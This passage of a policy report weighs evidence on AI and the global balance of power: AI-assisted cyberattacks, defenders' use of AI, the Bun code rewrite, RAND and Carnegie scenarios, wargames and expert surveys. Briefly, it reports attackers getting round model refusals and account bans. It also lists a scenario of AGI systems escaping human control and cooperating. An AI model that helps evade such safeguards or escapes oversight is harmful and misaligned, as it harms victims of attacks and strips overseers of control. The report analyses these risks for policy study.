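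Developers can hinder attackers who use hosted models by closing accounts and training models to refuse. One hacker in Taiwan ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organizations, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. Commercial models refused to carry out the attacks, so the hacker turned to weaker models on rented machines and still obtained medical and personal data. The French-speaking activist avoided account bans for a month by using keys stolen from other AI customers. These controls slow attackers down but will matter less as downloadable models improve.

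### Why the recorded cases are a poor sample

If all of an attacker's attempts fail, there is no victim to report them. In the September campaign, about eleven in twelve attempts had not succeeded. Outsiders know this only because Fagerland found the hacker's control software exposed on the internet and could watch the agents at work.

Careless attackers are also easier to find. Researchers found the firewall attacker, the near-beginner and the hacker in Taiwan because each had left files where others could read them. People who use AI more skilfully probably escape notice more often, so amateurs may do a smaller share of AI-assisted hacking than the known cases suggest.

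Most of the reports come from companies with something to gain. Publishing cases about Claude lets Anthropic show that it watches for misuse, but a frightening case also advertises Claude's capabilities. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. AWS did not name the AI services that the firewall attacker used, and its parent company, Amazon, is a major investor in Anthropic. The cases are also selected. Anthropic says those in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

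Second-hand accounts are even less reliable. TechRadar describes the Mexican attacker as one person, while OODA Loop refers to a few people. The OECD's AI incident monitor classified the water utility attack from a press article, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). A rising count of such incidents could therefore partly reflect growing press interest.

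Police cases help check claims about AI use, because investigators can seize machines and question suspects. Darik News' *ГДБОП задържа 19-годишен хакер* (2026) reports that Bulgarian police detained a 19-year-old in October 2026 on suspicion of using AI to attack public institutions, national broadcasters and about a dozen companies. Those allegations had not been proven in court. In the Korean case, extensive AI use cannot explain all 90 break-ins, because the attacks began in September 2025 and the alleged ringleader reportedly started using AI extensively only in August 2026.

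### What defenders gained

Defenders use the same systems. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze data from the GTG-1002 campaign. Korean police used an AI system to examine logs from the hacked organizations, and they arrested all seven suspects within about four months of starting their investigation. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. If a developer fixes such a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never use AI.

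Some defenders also had better AI than the attackers. About 200 selected organizations had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, while Anthropic found no hacking operations that used its Mythos or Fable models. Large organizations were in a good position to get this kind of access first.

It is less clear that large organizations repair their systems faster. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar devices, and took a median of 32 days. AI-assisted attackers can go from first gaining access to stealing data in bulk in hours. Verizon also found ransomware in 88 percent of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 39 percent at large ones. This suggests that breaches affect small firms differently, but it does not measure how quickly they patch.

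The firewall attacker usually moved on when an organization had patched its software and closed unneeded connections. A large organization can pay staff to do this, but it has more machines, more old software and more suppliers to watch. Cummins, a large engine maker named among the September victims, said it was investigating a possible attack on a website run by an outside vendor.

A small firm may be safer than a large one if its cloud provider installs updates automatically, but it then depends on that provider. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers. Large organizations therefore have a clearer advantage in using the best AI to find flaws than in fixing them.

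### One engineer and half a million lines of code

The most detailed case of productive use is Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026.

Sumner spent about three hours planning with Claude and tested the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. Some wrote code, while others saw only the finished changes and looked for mistakes in them. Early on, some copies began undoing each other's work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full translation took about two days. None of it worked at first, so Claude spent much of the remaining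 time getting the code to run and pass Bun's tests.

At public prices, the AI use would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks the job would otherwise have taken three engineers a year, so the AI would have cost about $55,000 for each engineer-year of work it replaced, far less than an experienced engineer earns in the United States. The translation introduced 19 known errors, which Bun's team fixed, and the new version removed 128 older ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it already ran on the new version of Bun, which is independent evidence that the new version worked well enough for wide use.

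Bun was an unusually suitable project because its tests made more than a million automatic checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same tests could check both versions. They replaced much of the human checking that held back the release of AI-written code in the study by Demirer and colleagues. A ministry that wants AI to draft a policy has no comparable way to test whether the policy is right.

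Sumner was also far from typical. He had written the first version of Bun alone in a year, without AI. He worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and used Fable 5 almost a month before the public could. His case is strong evidence that one expert can now do a team's work, but it gives little reason to think an outsider could compete with the company that supplies the AI.

### Very small firms

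If AI is giving individuals the reach of companies, more very small firms should be earning large revenues. A few have done extremely well, including Base44, which lets people create apps by describing them. Its founder, the Israeli programmer Maor Shlomo, sold it to the web company Wix for about $80 million in June 2025, when it was six months old and had eight employees and about 250,000 users.

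Broader figures are harder to interpret. The US Census Bureau counted about 27 million businesses without employees in 2019 and almost 30 million in 2022, when their average revenue was about $57,000. Nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so further growth alone would not show that AI had an effect. Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, found that the share of new startups with a single founder rose from about 24 percent in 2019 to 36 percent in the first half of 2025. But a startup with one founder may have many employees, and neither figure measures how much revenue came from using AI.

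A small firm's success can also end its independence. Base44 ran on AI models from larger companies, and although Shlomo made a fortune, Wix now owns the product. Anthropic has likewise acquired Bun.

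## Scenario exercises and expert surveys

Trials and recorded cases describe existing AI, so researchers study how AGI might change the world order by writing scenarios, running games in which players respond to an imaginary crisis, and surveying experts. A scenario can expose the assumptions behind an outcome, a game can show how its players reason, and a survey can show what its respondents believe. None of these methods measures how likely an outcome is.

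### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight possible worlds shaped by AGI. They drafted scenarios from existing research and revised them after discussing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They looked for the outcomes with the greatest effects rather than the most probable ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it.

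The study borrows from assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list a plan's assumptions and watch for signs that one of them is failing. The study therefore lists each scenario's main assumptions, so a reader who finds a scenario far-fetched can say which assumption seems wrong.

The scenarios differ in whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one actor leads, and in who is stronger afterwards.

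| Who gains | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: allies adopt AGI quickly and keep chips from their rivals | The New '90s: the United States controls the best AGI |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2: China draws level with the United States | Authoritarian Advantage: China gets more from AGI than democracies do |
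| Neither | The Wild Frontier: AGI spreads to almost everyone | The AGI Coup: AGI systems escape human control and cooperate |
| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty, which both leaders evade | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears permanent decline and risks war |

In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and easy to build. Export controls fail, new manufacturers learn to make advanced chips, and powerful models spread because developers publish them or thieves steal them. Governments, companies, criminals and political radicals use AGI for their own ends, and the less cautious ones train dangerous systems. The United States might have to deal with rapid automation, sophisticated cyberattacks and hostile states all at once. Its rivals have much the same problems and, like the United States, lose power to smaller actors.

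In the "Cold War 2" scenario, AGI is so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China each try to keep chips and research from the other, but they end up with roughly equal systems. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military lead. Each superpower also tries to lock other countries into its own AGI, so those countries could gain access to AGI but become more dependent on the superpower that supplies it.

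The scenario "The New '90s" is named after the decade when the United States had no equal. In it, AI proves much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of AI development instead of letting the technology spread. Foreign developers build AGI more than a year after the United States and are years behind in applying it. Washington decides who else may use the most advanced systems.

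| | The Wild Frontier | Cold War 2 | The New '90s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of building AGI** | Low | High | High |
| **Controls on chips and models** | Fail against almost everyone | Fail between the two superpowers | Keep rivals more than a year behind |
| **Who controls access** | Nobody | Washington and Beijing | Washington |
| **Closest type of order** | Nonpolar | Bipolar | Unipolar |

The evidence from 2026 does not fully fit any of these three scenarios. Frontier training is still expensive, as in "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s", but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, which is closer to "The Wild Frontier". The study sorts its scenarios by who develops AGI, not by who can run it, so it has no separate scenario in which two countries build the best systems and many others run slightly older ones.

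"The New '90s" also requires the United States to depend on other countries far less than it does now, when Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. The US lead might also be too short. In the earlier growth examples, a one-year lead produced dominance only if output eventually doubled every three months, though the lead could be several years longer if rivals were slow to apply AGI.

The United States could extend its lead even if several countries develop AGI. In the coalition scenario, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all succeed, but American companies, universities and defence organizations put AGI to use quickly, and chip restrictions stop China from fully exploiting its own breakthrough. This outcome depends on allies cooperating with Washington, which they may be less willing to do since it cut off their access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Pavel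 and colleagues are also unsure how much being first matters, because a close follower might obtain most of the benefits.

The "neo-medieval" order comes from an earlier set of futures that the researchers showed their interviewees. In it, groups and companies use AGI, states weaken, societies fragment and warfare becomes informal. The name refers to medieval Europe, where kings shared authority with the Church, local lords and self-governing cities. The political scientist Hedley Bull used the same comparison in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) to describe a possible future in which people owed loyalty to several overlapping authorities. Such an order would be nonpolar, not multipolar, and ordinary people might be less free in it than under a strong state, because whoever controlled the local AGI could rule them.

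None of the eight final scenarios ends with several states as poles. The study classifies outcomes by what happens to the United States and its adversaries, so it has no category for a world in which India or a united Europe became a pole. Pavel and colleagues mention that both the United States and its adversaries might gain power relative to everyone else, but they treat this as part of the scenarios in which one side does better. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also concentrates on American and Chinese competition. That focus is reasonable given how much compute the two countries have, but the lack of a multipolar scenario in such studies doesn't show that one is impossible.

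RAND's researchers also assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world. In two of their scenarios, development stops because of a treaty or a conflict, not because of technical limits. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a "Plateau" scenario, in which AI does reach such limits and remains useful only for narrow applications. In that scenario, models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026, which does not match their actual progress that year. A later plateau would still give followers time to catch up and make a sudden American lead less likely.

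The interviews are useful mainly for the reasons people gave. The researchers asked which future seemed most likely, but published the main themes without saying how many people chose each answer. Many interviewees thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, while a world with many would let untrustworthy actors use them. They also worried about power concentrating in a few states or companies. Open-source development might reduce that concentration but could cause widespread disruption. Most interviewees were AI experts, so Pavel and colleagues warn that the scenarios may give technical factors too much weight.

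### Carnegie's four worlds for middle powers

Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment start from the position of middle powers instead. Their October 2026 analysis uses two variables: how fast the best AI improves, and how far it leads open models and other cheap alternatives (the "frontier premium"). The last column of the table gives the winners these variables imply.

| World | Progress | Gap | Who would probably gain |
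|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States, and countries that supply something it needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leading countries and the partners they favour |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that can reorganize quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that spread AI widely through their economies |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group develops systems that others cannot easily copy. American laboratories prevent distillation and protect their research, while the United States keeps its lead in chips. Even China quickly falls behind. As models gain stronger cyber and military capabilities, security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use them. Allied governments might negotiate access for their own agencies, but their companies and citizens could have only weaker systems. A country such as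 the Netherlands would be safer than most because American AI companies need its chipmaking machines.

If progress is slow and the gap is large, the leaders could still offer different countries different levels of access. Losing access would be a less urgent problem than in Chokepoint World, because a country would have longer to develop a substitute before the best systems improved much. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* predicts that control of chips and large data centres will be crucial if progress is slow and bottlenecks persist, and that smaller states will depend on whoever owns the infrastructure. This would favour a bipolar order if the United States and China both kept their supplies, or a unipolar one if China could not.

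Transform or Die is the most promising of the four scenarios for small actors that can change quickly. Nearly everyone could obtain excellent AI soon after its invention, so much would depend on how well a government could reorganize its ministries, schools and armed forces. Georgetown Law expects smaller states to adopt frontier capabilities through hosted services and open models if progress is fast and copying is easy, and considers institutional agility more important than stockpiles of chips. But a country with more chips could still run more copies of the same model. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a policy workshop report, warns that slow or inadequate adoption could cause relative economic and military decline.

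Adopt for Advantage is the scenario closest to Ding's account of earlier industrial revolutions. In it, the best systems are only slightly better than cheap ones and improve slowly enough for companies to learn how to use them. Small, rich countries that already lead in adoption, such as Singapore, would do well. For a new great power to emerge, a larger country such as India would have to spread AI much further through its economy.

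Winter-Levy and his colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are hard to separate. If open models stay the same number of months behind, faster progress widens the capability gap. A world with fast progress and a small gap is therefore harder to reach than its equal place in the grid suggests, because copying would also have to speed up.

Because governments do not know which scenario will occur, Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend choices that would help in several. Their example of an early bet that succeeded is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Few countries could repeat Taiwan's success, but many could keep several suppliers of AI and train their officials to use open models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* offers these countries some hope because it describes America's opportunity to shape the spread of AI as narrow and likely to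 shrink.

A middle power could do well in any of these worlds without becoming a pole, because a pole also needs military strength, which the two variables do not measure.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND also runs "Day After AGI" games, in which people play government officials responding to a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one game. Players advised the American president in a discussion led by someone acting as national security adviser.

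The game began with intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Players then learned that a leading American company wanted direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. They had to judge whether either claim was credible and decide what the government should do.

Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some saw an opportunity to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players also wanted the government to understand frontier AI much better and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. None of these measures would necessarily spread AGI to other countries. Access to classified data could make the leading American systems more useful to the government and harder for outsiders to match.

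Players disagreed most sharply over China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The first policy could make a unipolar order more likely if it worked, while the second would probably leave two leading powers.

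Beliefs about first-mover advantage also had a large effect. Players who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted to act aggressively and bypass the government's usual procedures. Others worried more about provoking a conflict with China. Predd and colleagues add that players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought they had. Two officials with the same intelligence report could therefore recommend opposite policies if one took "AGI" to mean a useful office worker and the other a system that would soon surpass every expert.

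The $200 billion Chinese programme in the game is about twice the projected capital spending of China's largest technology companies in 2026, but only about a quarter of the figure for their American counterparts. Real officials might therefore find the sum less alarming than the players did. They could be more alarmed if China obtained more advanced chips or used them much more efficiently.

Another set of games tested whether a country with advanced AI might be vulnerable at home. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026, with players who included former federal officials. The players faced a Chinese information campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI, including over job losses, and later escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

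The players found that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate. False or hostile messages worked because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. Players also struggled to tell whether a protest, an intrusion and an attack were part of the same foreign campaign. They wanted faster information sharing, support for workers who lost their jobs, and joint responses with allies. On this view, a government could lead the world in AI and still lose some of its freedom to act abroad because its own citizens distrusted it.

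RAND has extended the games to other countries and problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games held in Europe or based on European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, including one set of sessions about energy on the Korean Peninsula. These games include countries that the two-superpower scenario leaves out, but their designers still chose the crisis that each one begins with.

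A game can show officials, before an emergency, that a plan is missing or that they disagree. It gives weaker evidence about what they would decide in a real one, because a player who recommends confronting China does not have to face an angry ally or explain a war to voters. "Two Moonshots" is therefore more useful for showing that different estimates of first-mover advantage, safety and available time led people to different policies than for showing which policies they chose.

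### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy organization, asked its members and partner institutes how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents moved a slider from 0 (two or three actors could build frontier systems) to 100 (dozens could do so independently).

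In all, 46 percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion. The survey did not use a random sample, and Brandt and Segal do not claim that it did. Even a random sample of 362 people would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so a result this close would not show a clear majority.

Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the average does not show. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60, while the rest gathered towards the two ends. Some may have disagreed about technology, such as whether larger training runs will keep producing better models. Others may have understood the question differently. Two respondents who expected the same world in 2035 could have put the slider at opposite ends if one was counting countries, only two of which build frontier AI today, and the other was counting the many more companies that do.

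This makes the survey a poor test of multipolarity. A world in which five states could each build frontier AI would fall between the survey's two extreme definitions, where few respondents put their answers. If dozens of actors could build it but most were companies or small groups, the world might be nonpolar. If most of the builders relied on American chips, being able to train a model would still not make their countries poles.

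Younger respondents were much more likely to expect concentration. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected it, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. In the two younger groups combined, about 57 percent expected concentration, which reverses the overall result. The oldest group was the largest of the three, so a different mix of ages could have changed that result. These figures don't show whether the younger respondents understood AI better or the older ones had learned from seeing earlier technologies spread.

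Brandt and Segal also asked which events would change the distribution of frontier AI.

| Event | Most common expected effect | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A government nationalizes a frontier laboratory, or a serious AI accident occurs | Concentration | More than 60% |
| A developer releases a major open-source frontier model | Diffusion | More than 65% |
| Countries in the Global South form a coalition to share compute | Diffusion | More than 65% |
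| The United States and China enter a conflict | Concentration | 53% |
| Governments agree on a binding international treaty | Concentration | 43% |
| Large protests against AI take place | Little effect | 54% |

The answers about treaties and accidents suggest that safety and wide access may conflict. More than 70 percent of respondents thought that either event would make governance more coherent, meaning that countries would follow more similar rules. But many also expected these events to concentrate frontier AI. A treaty could resemble the agreements that let a few countries keep nuclear weapons while limiting everyone else. It could make an accident less likely but also prevent new AI powers from emerging.

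An open-source release would spread the ability to run a model faster than the ability to build one, though respondents may have expected published methods to help new developers too. A compute coalition in the Global South would address a shortage of computing power, but it would still need suppliers willing to sell it advanced chips.

Most respondents thought technical progress towards small models that need less energy, data and money was the more likely route for the Global South to become a major player in AI. They did not expect political cooperation to achieve this. If they are right about small models, poorer countries could gain capability without first matching the large data centres of the United States and China. But slightly more than half expected the economic gains from AI to go mainly to a few people in the most developed economies.

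Nearly 70 percent of respondents also thought frontier laboratories would gain more political leverage from AI than any other kind of nonstate actor. This result supports the idea that power will spread beyond governments, but it does not mean that respondents expect the laboratories to overpower their home states.

They were much less hopeful about international rules. More than 80 percent expected governance to be poorly coordinated in 2035. The most common view was that a binding multilateral treaty would most likely start with an agreement between Washington and Beijing, though many also gave the European Union an important role. A treaty that depends on those two countries agreeing first suggests a more bipolar distribution of power than wide participation in AI summits would.

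Of the survey respondents who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America. South and Southeast Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America each accounted for less than 1 percent or had too few respondents to be reported separately. The June access ban began only four days before the survey closed, so most respondents answered without having seen how quickly Washington could cut off foreign users. People in the countries most affected by such a decision also had little weight in the results.

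### Surveys that ask about multipolarity

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* asks more directly about the future world order. It surveys experts on the political environment they expect in ten years, and in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, about two-thirds chose a multipolar or fragmented order over alternatives that included a bipolar one. This is strong evidence that many of the experts surveyed expect multipolarity, but someone who expects five great powers and someone who expects states to lose control to companies and armed groups could both choose the same answer.

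In late 2024, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed more than 350 strategists, and nearly half expected the world to be largely divided into blocs aligned with the United States and China by 2035. This can be consistent with the World Economic Forum's result, because two blocs can contain several poles, as they did in 1914. Someone could expect India or a united Europe to become strong enough to be a pole while remaining closer to Washington than to Beijing.

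Expectations also vary by country. A poll that the European Council on Foreign Relations published in 2023 found that people in Europe and the United States more often expected two blocs than several comparable powers, while people in China and Russia more often expected power to be spread more evenly. The poll surveyed the public, not specialists, and the Chinese and Russian governments promote multipolarity as a goal. Even so, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about any forecast based mainly on experts in North America.

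None of these surveys isolates the effect of AGI. Someone might expect a multipolar world because India's economy is growing or American alliances are weakening, and think that AI will make little difference. To find out whether people think wide access to AGI would lead to multipolarity, researchers would have to ask the same respondents how many poles they expect if AGI becomes widely accessible and how many if only a few actors control it. If 60 percent expected multipolarity in both cases, that would show that they expect a multipolar world, but not that they expect access to AGI to cause it.
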